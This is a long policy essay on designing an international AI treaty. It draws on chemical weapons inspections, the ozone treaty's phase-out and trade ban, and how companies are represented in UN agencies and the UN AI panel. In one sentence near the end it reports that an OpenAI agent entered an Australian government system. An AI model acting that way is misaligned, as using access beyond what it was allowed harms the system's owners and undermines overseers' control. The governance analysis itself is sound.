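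AI companies differ most from chemical companies in how much a treaty could cost them. The OPCW's industry inspections took 2,223 inspector-days in 2024, about what ten people work in a year, and a typical plant spends about a day on inspection every few decades. The treaty barely affected what the companies sold, because hardly any of them made money from chemical weapons. Inspections of data centres could also take little of companies' time, but a limit on superintelligence would restrict the product that AI companies are racing to build. The chemical precedent therefore supports a treaty on reporting and inspection much better than one that caps what companies may develop. The ozone treaty, which phased out products that companies were selling at a profit, is a better precedent for a cap.

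Trade rules could still lead the companies to support a treaty. The main maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines is in the Netherlands. If the Netherlands and other supplier countries joined an AI treaty that banned sales to non-members, American companies would have a strong reason to want their government to join. The supplier countries would have to withstand American pressure, however, and none has offered to try.

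Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning an AI standards body, although governments have not agreed on what they want to prohibit. With chemical weapons, governments first chose a complete ban and then asked companies how to inspect for it. This let the companies influence the inspection method but not choose the goal.

A government that wants to inspect plants in Russia or Iran must accept the same inspections at home, as NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, points out. Likewise, if the United States wants to inspect Chinese data centres, OpenAI and Google will have to open theirs. Both governments could start with trial inspections of their own companies, as Australia did with a chemical plant seven years before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could try to establish how much computing a training run had used while the company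 hid everything it considered secret. If they failed, negotiators would learn which secrets the company had to reveal, or which instruments to install, before promising that inspections would work.

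## The ozone treaty: how producers came to accept a phase-out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led companies to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which they were still selling around the world, so it is the nearest precedent for a cap on what AI companies may build. These gases cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and blew bubbles into insulating foam. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for about a decade. It then backed international limits, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

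### From a freeze to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna in which they promised to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica the same year.

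UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), agreed on 16 September, required each party to hold its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. It set similar limits on production. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each gas weighted by how harmful it is, so a country could start with whichever cuts did the most good. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person could delay each step by ten years.

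The parties soon went much further. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they brought the date forward for richer countries. They also added CFC substitutes to the treaty as their drawbacks became clear. HCFCs still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. HFCs do not, but they warm the climate.

| Substances | 1987 text | Later target, richer countries | Later target, developing countries |
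|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Half the 1986 level from 1998 | Phase-out by the end of 1995 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| **Halons, used in fire extinguishers** | Freeze from 1992 | Phase-out by the end of 1993 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| **HCFCs** | No limit | Phase-out by 2020, except for servicing | Phase-out by 2030, except for servicing |
| **HFCs** | No limit | 85 per cent cut by 2036 | 80 or 85 per cent cut by the mid-2040s |

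Every UN member has joined the treaty. According to the countries' own reports, production and use of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by about 98 per cent since 1990. Scientists can check these reports by measuring the gases in the air. They found that emissions of one CFC had risen after 2012, although reported production had stopped, and traced much of the increase to eastern China (a case Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman mention). China then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. A party that breaks the rules usually gets help to comply, but in serious cases the others can suspend its rights under the treaty.

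### Tightening without ratification

An amendment to a treaty normally binds only the countries that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for changing the limits on substances it already covers. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they vote. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

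The London meeting adopted adjustments and an amendment on 29 June 1990. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which created the fund for developing countries and added new chemicals, needed ratifications and did not enter into force until August 1992.

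The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure would suit an AI treaty, whose computing thresholds would need frequent changes. Its original voting rule, which required a majority representing half of the world's CFC consumption, would be harder to copy. If the rule used computing power instead, the United States, with about three-quarters of the world's total, could block any change alone, while China could not. The ozone treaty later replaced its consumption test with separate majorities among richer and developing countries. An AI treaty could require the consent of both the United States and China, but then either country could keep an outdated threshold in place.

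### How the trade ban made joining worthwhile

The parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They were also to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Negotiators considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Experts judged this unworkable, and the parties never adopted it.

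The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that a treaty has to change countries' incentives so that cooperating is in their interest, and that few treaties besides the ozone treaty have done so. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, presents a later version of Barrett's model. An example with invented numbers shows how it works.

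Suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all ten give them up, each gains 20 − 10 = 10. But a country acting alone pays 10 to gain 2, so each would rather leave the job to the others. Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that a country loses 3 for every partner it can no longer trade with. If *z* other countries have joined, the payoffs are:

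joining = 2(*z* + 1) − 10 − 3(9 − *z*)

staying out = 2*z* − 3*z*

| Other members | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, trade ban | Stay out, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | −8 | 0 | −35 | 0 |
| **5** | 2 | 10 | −10 | −5 |
| **6** | 4 | 12 | −5 | −6 |
| **9** | 10 | 18 | 10 | −9 |

Without the ban, a country is always better off by 8 if it stays out. With the ban, joining is better once six others have joined, and each new member makes staying out worse for the rest. Reaching six is difficult because the first country to join would lose 35. The Montreal Protocol therefore took effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. It entered into force on 1 January 1989.

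The fund makes it easier for poorer countries to join. Richer countries pay the poorer countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of switching to substitutes. In the example, a country whose costs the fund covered in full would join once five others had. A committee with seven members from each group runs the fund. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) reports that contributions had passed $2.5 billion by 2009, and argues that the payments also made the trade threat fair, since no developing country would lose by joining.

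Some evidence suggests that the ban worked as the model predicts. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites research by Ulrich Wagner showing that, because of the trade restriction, early ratifications caused other countries to ratify. Policy Exchange adds that the parties never had to carry out the threat. The threat was believable because they feared production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty.

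### Why DuPont changed its mind

In the mid-1970s DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. In June 1975 it promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making any that reputable evidence showed to be harmful. Two weeks later a trade magazine quoted its chairman as calling the theory that CFCs deplete ozone "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a case study critical of the company. American consumers turned against aerosols anyway, and federal regulators then banned most of them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market as a result, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

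In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits, and DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against them. The pressure for regulation soon faded, as new scientific reports predicted less ozone loss and the Reagan administration had little interest in regulating. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

DuPont changed its position in 1986. Two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tested. That September DuPont endorsed international limits, though it thought the science justified only a cap on production, not a cut. On 15 March 1988 an international scientific panel, with McFarland as its only industry member, reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced its phase-out nine days later.

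DuPont attributed the decision to science, and the timing in 1988 supports this. Earlier that month, its chairman had told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. A DuPont official later testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives science much of the credit for the treaty, along with diplomacy. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) stresses authoritative scientific assessments, which limited what opponents could plausibly dispute. But science explains the 1988 pledge better than the 1986 change, when researchers were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic hole.

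The threat of American regulation fits the events of 1986 better. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Steed and the head of the industry alliance thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted. After its experience with aerosols, DuPont had good reason to prefer rules that also bound its European competitors. It also hoped for more time, since the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a phase-out within ten years and DuPont wanted 20 to 30.

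Maxwell and Briscoe put the most weight on profit in explaining why producers accepted a phase-out. The main CFCs were cheap bulk chemicals whose price, after inflation, had not risen for over a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that chemical companies make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, according to Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, so the popular claim that it gave up CFCs because its patents were running out is wrong.

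The best test of the profit explanation is the early 1980s, when DuPont already knew of possible substitutes and nobody was threatening to restrict CFCs. DuPont shelved the research because customers would not pay more while the old gases were available, so profit alone cannot explain the change. Regulation made the substitutes worth developing, and the findings of 1988 probably explain why DuPont then acted within days. Profits were also less certain than they looked. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or redesigned their processes to avoid cleaning, and Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs.

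### Company engineers on the technical panels

DuPont's Canadian subsidiary attended the Montreal conference as an observer, as did Greenpeace and the US Air Force. Industry has had more influence since then through the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which tells the parties what substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost. Several committees of about 20 people each support the panel, and many of their members work for the affected industries.

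UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8* sets out the rules. Governments nominate the panel's 18 to 22 members, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. The parties also appoint the heads of each committee, who choose its other members after consulting the panel and the candidates' governments. About half the members should come from developing countries. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer or a government. They work by consensus, but their reports must include minority views. The panel may not recommend policy or judge a country's plans, so the parties alone decide whether to ban a chemical.

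Panel members must disclose their interests every year, including jobs, shares and patents, and report any important change within 30 days. Working for an affected company does not automatically disqualify anyone. A conflict exists if a reasonable person would think that the interest significantly impaired the member's objectivity or gave someone an unfair advantage. The member may then have to stay out of the decision, or the discussion as well. If consultation does not settle the matter, three-quarters of the panel can exclude the member from the topic. A member may keep a commercial secret, but must disclose that they are withholding it and take no part in related work.

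Policy Exchange credits these engineers with making the targets realistic, because the people who had to meet the deadlines had helped judge whether they could be met. Their reports also encouraged innovation, because a company that developed a good substitute could expect the parties to ban the chemical it replaced.

An AI treaty could use similar panels to judge, for example, whether a method of monitoring AI agents was ready for general use. Recruiting members would be harder, because refrigeration engineers worked for many manufacturers and users of CFCs, whereas much of the knowledge about frontier models belongs to a handful of competing companies. If those companies' engineers had to leave the discussion whenever a trade secret was relevant, few people who understood the newest models might remain.

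### What would replace the product in AI

DuPont's customers used CFCs to keep food cold, and another gas could do that. Customers of AI companies want working software or new medicines, and models well below superintelligence already supply some of both. The closest equivalent to a substitute gas would be an AI system that does most of this work and that its developer can show is under control. It might cost more to build, but a treaty that banned less controllable systems would create a market for it. The company with the best safety methods would then profit, as DuPont hoped to profit from its chemistry. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between companies and environmentalists coalitions of "the green and the greedy". A similar alliance over AI would be open to the complaint, made by Cohere's Aidan Gomez, that safety rules can serve the leading companies.

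The comparison with superintelligence is weakest on substitutes. A new coolant only had to match the old one, but a system limited to be safe would by definition do less than a superintelligence. Countries gave up no military power by replacing CFCs, as they might by forgoing superintelligence. Chemists had identified possible substitutes before the treaty, but no one has found a reliable way to control a superintelligence. CFCs were also one ageing business among DuPont's many, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models for nearly everything they sell.

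For trade, the nearest equivalents of CFCs are advanced chips and the machines that make them, which members could refuse to sell to non-members. Internet access to a member's models is more like a refrigerator containing CFCs, and the member could cut it off. Software or a drug designed with a prohibited model is like a circuit board cleaned with CFCs, because a customs officer cannot tell how it was made. Models are also easier to smuggle. Criminals who sold illegal CFCs in the 1990s had to keep producing and shipping them, whereas a stolen model needs to cross a border only once and can then be copied.

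Tipping would also be less reliable in AI because so few countries are important. All countries mattered equally in the example, but a coalition without the United States could never reach two-thirds of the world's computing power. Outsiders might also retaliate, and China could restrict rare earths in response to a ban on chips. Barrett and Dannenberg find that retaliation makes a trade threat more likely to fail to change anyone's best choice. Even where a tipping point still exists, countries may not reach it.

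A narrower AI treaty that prohibited only models that will help a stranger design a pathogen would resemble the ozone treaty more closely. Companies already sell models with safeguards against this, and most customers lose little by using them. A substitute would therefore exist before the ban, as it did with CFCs, though the safeguards are imperfect, especially in open models.

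## How companies are represented in existing international organisations

A company cannot join a treaty, but international organisations let companies take part in other ways, from making a single speech to voting on a treaty's text. The International Telecommunication Union charges companies a fee to participate, governments may let companies represent them at the International Maritime Organization, and the parties to the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control try to exclude tobacco companies altogether. An AI organisation would have to choose among these arrangements, and its choice would affect how easily the industry could capture it.

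### Guests, associations and observers

A guest has the weakest position, with no right to return or to see a draft resolution. Rule 39 of the Security Council's rules of procedure lets the Council invite UN officials "or other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose". *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council procedure, quotes the rule and describes a dispute over it in October 2020, when Russia wanted the Council to hear José Bustani, a former head of the OPCW, on chemical weapons in Syria. Three members voted to invite him, six against, and six abstained, so the Russian ambassador read out Bustani's statement instead. The company heads who spoke about AI in September 2026 also needed an invitation. The rule does not require speakers to disclose their financial interests.

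A company that wants a permanent right to speak usually goes through an association. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) grants consultative status to non-governmental organisations under a 1996 resolution. An applicant must have existed for at least two years and have the authority to speak for its members, and a committee of 19 states examines its application. The highest of the three grades allows an organisation to propose agenda items, speak at meetings and circulate statements of up to 2,000 words. The organisation pays no fee but must report on its work every four years. It must also openly declare any money from governments, as the drafters seem to have worried more about hidden influence from states than from companies.

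More than 6,000 organisations have consultative status, including the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which has had it since 1946. In 2016 the ICC also became the first business organisation with observer status in the General Assembly. It has no vote, but while governments were negotiating the resolution that founded the UN's AI panel, it proposed edits to an early draft (ICC, 2025). The edits were meant to make clear that the panel "does not conduct new research" but distils existing knowledge. The final resolution limits the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The ICC may not have caused this, since governments had their own reasons to want an inexpensive panel. But the limit suits AI companies, because a panel with its own research programme might have asked to test their models.

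Observers can also help to draft rules. At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Air Transport Association represents about 350 airlines. Other associations represent airports, pilots and aircraft makers, and Boeing has no seat of its own. The associations' experts help to draft safety standards in technical panels, and the ICAO Council, made up of 36 states, adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote.

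Observers can win important concessions even though they cannot vote. Under an ICAO scheme, airlines must offset the growth in their emissions, which the scheme originally measured against the average for 2019 and 2020. When the pandemic grounded most aircraft, that average fell, and airlines faced a much larger bill once traffic recovered. Their association, an observer, asked for a baseline of 2019 alone, and the Council agreed in June 2020. The request was defensible, since nobody had designed the scheme with a pandemic in mind, but the change also meant that airlines owed nothing for 2021 to 2023.

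### Delegates, paying members and voters

Governments can also put company employees in their own delegations. These employees sit behind the country's nameplate, read the documents it receives and may speak for it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, lets each member state choose its own delegates.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) admits companies as members. It says it has 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. If its home government agrees, a company can become a "sector member" in any of the union's three sectors, which deal with radio, technical standards and development. Membership of the standards sector costs at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year, which is more than the 19,875 francs that the poorest member states may pay but trivial for Google or Huawei. A member company can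 submit proposals, nominate its staff to chair meetings and send engineers to the study groups that write standards.

Only states vote at the conferences of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and they control standards that affect regulation. Most technical standards take a faster route, in which a study group circulates a finished draft and governments and companies have four weeks to comment. The draft becomes a standard if nobody raises a substantial objection, so whoever writes it has a lot of influence. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies such as ZTE and Dahua were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance, and that developing countries often adopt such standards as policy. American companies had the same right to submit drafts but did much of their standards work elsewhere.

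The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, is the only UN agency where business votes on treaties. Each of its 187 member states sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to a yearly conference. Delegates vote individually, so an employers' delegate may vote against their own government. The government chooses the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the main employers' and workers' organisations, and pays for their travel. If it names only one of the two, that delegate may speak but not vote, so a government cannot give employers a vote without also naming a workers' delegate.

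A labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes, which would be 499 out of 748 if every delegate voted. The 187 employers could not block a convention alone, but if they all voted against it and all the workers voted for it, it would need the support of 312 of the 374 government delegates, or about five in six. Governments therefore have a strong reason to compromise with employers before the vote.

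Employers can also obstruct the organisation's other work. In 2012 they blocked the conference's yearly review of the worst violations because they denied that the main convention on freedom of association protects a right to strike. The dispute was still open in 2023, when the ILO's governing body referred it to the International Court of Justice.

The ILO's design depends on employers and workers both being organised enough to check each other. Trade unions have members, money and a century of practice in opposing employers, while AI companies have no comparable opponent. An AI body on the ILO model would have to decide who should sit opposite companies such as OpenAI. Independent safety researchers have a good claim, as do workers whose jobs AI may replace and people in countries with no AI company. Of these, only the workers have organisations in most countries that could choose a delegate.

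### Keeping an industry out

Governments have taken the opposite approach to tobacco. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires parties to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary and to make those meetings transparent. They also advise governments to refuse partnerships with the industry and to keep its employees out of their delegations to the treaty's conferences. The guidelines are based on the principle that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable.

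Tobacco companies still find ways to reach delegates. In 2017 Reuters published internal documents from Philip Morris International that described a campaign to influence the treaty, and reported that the company had lobbied delegates out of sight at the 2016 conference near Delhi. A ban on company employees also achieves little when a government shares the company's interests. In China the tobacco regulator and the company that makes nearly all the country's cigarettes are in effect one organisation, and its officials have served in the Chinese delegation.

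The World Health Organization's general rules on non-state actors, adopted in 2016, make finer distinctions. The organisation refuses to deal with the tobacco and arms industries. It can consult other companies, but only non-profit bodies, including business associations, can gain "official relations", which allow them to attend its governing meetings and speak but not vote. A public register describes the funding and governance of the groups it works with. The organisation treats a supposedly independent group as part of the private sector if companies have enough influence over it.

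An AI body would need this last rule because industry pays for much of the research on AI, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The ban on the arms industry would be harder to copy, because it is unclear whether an AI company that sells models to an army would count as part of that industry, and a strict reading could exclude several frontier developers.

A general ban on contact with companies would make little sense for AI, because a regulator that has never spoken to a frontier model's developers will struggle to judge the model, whereas health officials can understand smoking without a cigarette company's help. The tobacco guidelines' advice on open meetings and delegations would be easier to apply to AI.

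| Form | Access | Voice | Vote | Cost to the company | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invited speaker** (Security Council) | One meeting | One statement | None | None | Members may refuse the guest |
| **Association with consultative status** (ECOSOC) | Open meetings | Speeches and short written statements | None | Dues to the association | Admission by states, a report every four years |
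| **Observer association** (ICAO) | Meetings and technical panels | Comments and help with drafting | None | Dues to the association | States control admission and adopt the standards |
| **Member of a national delegation** (IMO) | Whatever the state can see | In the state's name | Through the state | Staff time | Up to each government |
| **Sector member** (ITU) | Study groups and their documents | Proposals, comments, chairing | None at conferences | At least 31,800 francs a year for standards | Home government's consent, states decide regulatory matters |
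| **Employers' delegate** (ILO) | The whole conference | Full right to speak | One of the country's four | None for travel | An equal vote for workers |
| **Excluded industry** (tobacco convention) | None | None | None | None | Limits on contact, open meetings |

### Who speaks for the shipping states

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the best-documented case of companies capturing an international organisation. Every merchant ship flies a country's flag, and much of the world's fleet is registered in a few countries that charge shipowners little tax. Some of these countries have private firms run their registers. International Registries, based in Virginia, runs the Marshall Islands' register, and another Virginia company runs Liberia's. These companies earn fees from shipowners and have sent staff to represent the two countries at the IMO.

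In 2015 Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, went to the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in London to ask for a target for shipping emissions. His country consists of low coral islands that rising seas could make uninhabitable. According to a 2021 New York Times investigation, the company that runs the country's ship registry usually occupied its seat, and de Brum had to claim the seat before he could speak. Delegates put off a decision on the target.

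Other countries besides the Marshall Islands had company staff in their delegations. InfluenceMap, a British research group, found in 2017 that 31 per cent of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had delegates who directly represented businesses. The New York Times later estimated that at least one delegate in four came from industry.

*Governance at the International Maritime Organisation*, a 2018 study by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, criticised rules that let governments appoint anyone to represent them. A company's employees could therefore help decide a country's position without declaring a conflict of interest. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas together paid 43.5 per cent of member states' contributions, which depend mainly on the size of a country's fleet. The study also criticised limits on what journalists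 could report from meetings.

Most of this evidence is about access rather than influence, and an engineer in a delegation may be there only to explain how a ship's engine works. But the IMO was also slow to act on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked rich countries to limit shipping emissions through the organisation, which did not adopt its first target for total emissions until 2018.

The Marshall Islands later began to represent themselves at the IMO, and in 2021 they and the Solomon Islands proposed charging ships $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero emissions around 2050. In October 2025 they were due to adopt a scheme that would charge ships for emissions above a limit. The United States did more to stop it than the industry did. The main shipowners' association supported the scheme, but governments postponed the vote for a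 year after the United States threatened the scheme's supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions.

The IMO has since made more of its documents and debates public. In 2021 its members also agreed to enlarge its governing council from 40 states to 52, subject to ratification. But it still lets governments choose their delegates. The UN climate talks have gone slightly further by requiring participants, since 2023, to disclose whom they work for. The published lists let campaigners count the 2,456 fossil fuel lobbyists who still attended that year's conference in Dubai and see who had brought them.

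The same problem could easily arise with AI. A government with three officials for all of technology policy might accept an offer from the owner of its largest data centre to send experts to an AI organisation at no charge. Two rules would limit the damage. Delegates would have to state publicly who pays them, and only public officials could speak or vote for a country.

### Company seats at the UN's dialogue and commission

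Almost any organisation can apply to attend the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. For the first session, in July 2026, a company needed a nomination letter on its letterhead, according to the United Nations. The organisers reviewed every request, and individuals without an organisation could not take part. Anyone could send written views beforehand, and the UN received 1,532 submissions. A government representative and a non-government representative co-chaired each of the four thematic discussions, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the dialogue.

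Governments could be this generous because the dialogue does not negotiate anything. Companies have a smaller role in the next stage. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for the chairs of the second dialogue to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The second dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They must take account of contributions from companies and others, but only governments take part in the agreement, so a company that wants to change the text will have to persuade a government to argue for the change.

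The resolution also encourages companies to help pay for the dialogue and the scientific panel, as long as the UN makes the contributions public. For the first session, three foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry supported participants from developing countries. The UN's list of these contributors included no AI company.

Company heads and presidents sit as equals on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union launched in July. Its joint chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Tanner and colleagues report that the members include heads of state or government from countries such as Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic are also members.

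The commission's influence will come from the subjects it chooses and the deals its members make. ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* lists the concentration of computing power and data among the questions the commission will study. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell or own much of that computing power, and the overview contains no procedure for members to declare interests or leave a discussion. ITU also wants the commission to make "public-private commitments" to speed up the use of AI. A president who needs a data centre and an executive who sells computing power could agree on such a commitment at a meeting, before any competitor had made an offer.

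The day after the commission first met, more than 45 organisations and experts published an open letter asking for strong representation of civil society and academia. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) accepts that governments and industry are indispensable but argues that they should not shape AI governance alone. The complaint has more force against the commission, which nobody can register for, than against the dialogue, where a campaign group can register in the same way as a company.

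### Company staff on the scientific panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI may include employees of the companies whose products it assesses, although the resolution that established it bars UN employees. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

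Four of the panel's 40 experts have their main job at a big American technology firm, by Oweke's count. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, a bank that the Russian state controls. None of the 40 works for OpenAI or Anthropic. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine expressed concern about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

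The founding resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also does not specify who decides whether an interest is serious or what the member must then do. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), member governments set the conflict-of-interest policy. The AI panel's two chairs and up to three vice-chairs must work out their own rules, although most of the panel's experts are unfamiliar with UN procedure and meet mainly online.

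A week after the panel published its first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it would stay independent. The panel's report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on a fortune made in technology. It did not give the amounts or conditions of the funding, or publish the members' interests. The critics stressed that this was not evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

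In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A link to a company's donor usually influences a member less than a salary from the company would, but readers cannot judge how much less unless they can see what each member declared.

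The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its own confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish every member's interests and set up a committee that can exclude members from a discussion. The ozone treaty's technical panels already have exclusion rules that the AI panel could adapt.

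Before the UN's scientific panel on AI existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a stricter design. It proposed an expert committee whose members had no direct ties to industry or government, with separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. Each working group could include up to three specialists with ties to industry, so company scientists could explain their models without taking part in the final judgement. But the rule on ties would exclude from the committee some of the people who know most about frontier models, including professors who work part-time for a developer.

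The panel would still depend on company evidence if it had no company employees, because there is a shortage of independent tests. Tucker and colleagues note that the first report warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on those developers' results.

The panel's budget could also compromise its independence. The resolution calls for the UN to support the panel "within existing resources". According to a UN transcript, when a journalist asked how an organisation that was running out of money would manage this, António Guterres answered that there would be many ways to find funding. AI companies could legally provide some of that funding. Tucker and colleagues propose paying for the panel from a common pool, so that no donor's money goes towards a particular report.

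Governments also wanted to keep the panel independent of UN offices, which compete for money and mandates. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, but the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel states that the office does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

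### Three ways for an AI company to be heard

Some companies employ staff to represent them at international organisations. Microsoft (2020) announced an office in New York devoted to the UN, which USCIB, an American business association, called unique among its members. By 2025 the team also worked in Geneva and Paris. According to ECOSOC (2025), the team's head, Chris Sharrock, co-chaired the digital policy committee of Business at OECD, which represents companies at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Microsoft can therefore make an argument in its own name and then repeat it as the view of business in general.

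Staff in a company's New York office can learn which diplomat is drafting which paragraph and offer technical advice at the right moment, even though the office gives the company no formal status at the UN. A small developer cannot afford such an office, and neither can many small countries, whose missions may have one person covering several committees.

A company that speaks for itself can make promises only for itself. Altman's promise to the Security Council that OpenAI would slow down again did not bind Google. But when a company speaks directly, everyone knows who made the promise and can later check whether the company kept it. The same is true of the companies' promises in the Paris Declaration. Disclosure rules are weak. The Security Council's rule on guests requires no disclosure, and the dialogue's registration page required proof of identity and affiliation but no list of financial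 interests.

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious association to represent the largest developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical safety guidance, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It could apply for consultative status, but it would have to persuade a committee of states to support its application and then submit a report every four years.

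An association can speak for its members but usually cannot make them keep their promises. It also tends to take positions that its most reluctant member will accept. If Anthropic wanted embedded evaluators and Meta did not, the forum would probably recommend something weaker. However, an association's technical advice can be more useful than one company's, because competitors have checked it. All six of these companies are American, so the forum cannot represent Chinese developers, and smaller companies such as Cohere would need another association.

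A government can bind every AI company on its territory to a treaty, including companies that opposed it. Companies can try to influence their government's position domestically. In the United States, organisations that spend above a certain amount on lobbying the federal government must file quarterly reports. They must report the subjects they lobbied on and the sums involved, but they need not disclose what they asked for.

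Representation through a national government works badly for a company that disagrees with that government. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026, during disputes with the US government over a Pentagon blacklist and export controls. Anthropic also wants common international rules that the Trump administration opposes. If only the US government spoke for American companies, other governments might never hear Anthropic's view.

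| Route | Whom it can commit | What it must disclose | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The company itself** | Itself, by a political promise | Usually its identity and little more | Companies without the money or fame to get a hearing |
| **An association** | Nobody, unless its members agree separately | Periodic reports and government funding, if it has consultative status | Companies outside the association |
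| **Its government** | The state, and through national law every company there | Whatever national lobbying law requires | Companies that disagree with the government, and foreign users |

An international AI organisation could use each route for a different purpose. It could accept binding commitments only from governments. It could take technical proposals from associations, which would have to publish their members and funding. To investigate an incident, it would need to question the developer directly. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI knew that one of its agents had entered an Australian government system, and neither an association nor the American government could have explained what OpenAI did next.

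## Intelsat and the proposal for a joint international AI project

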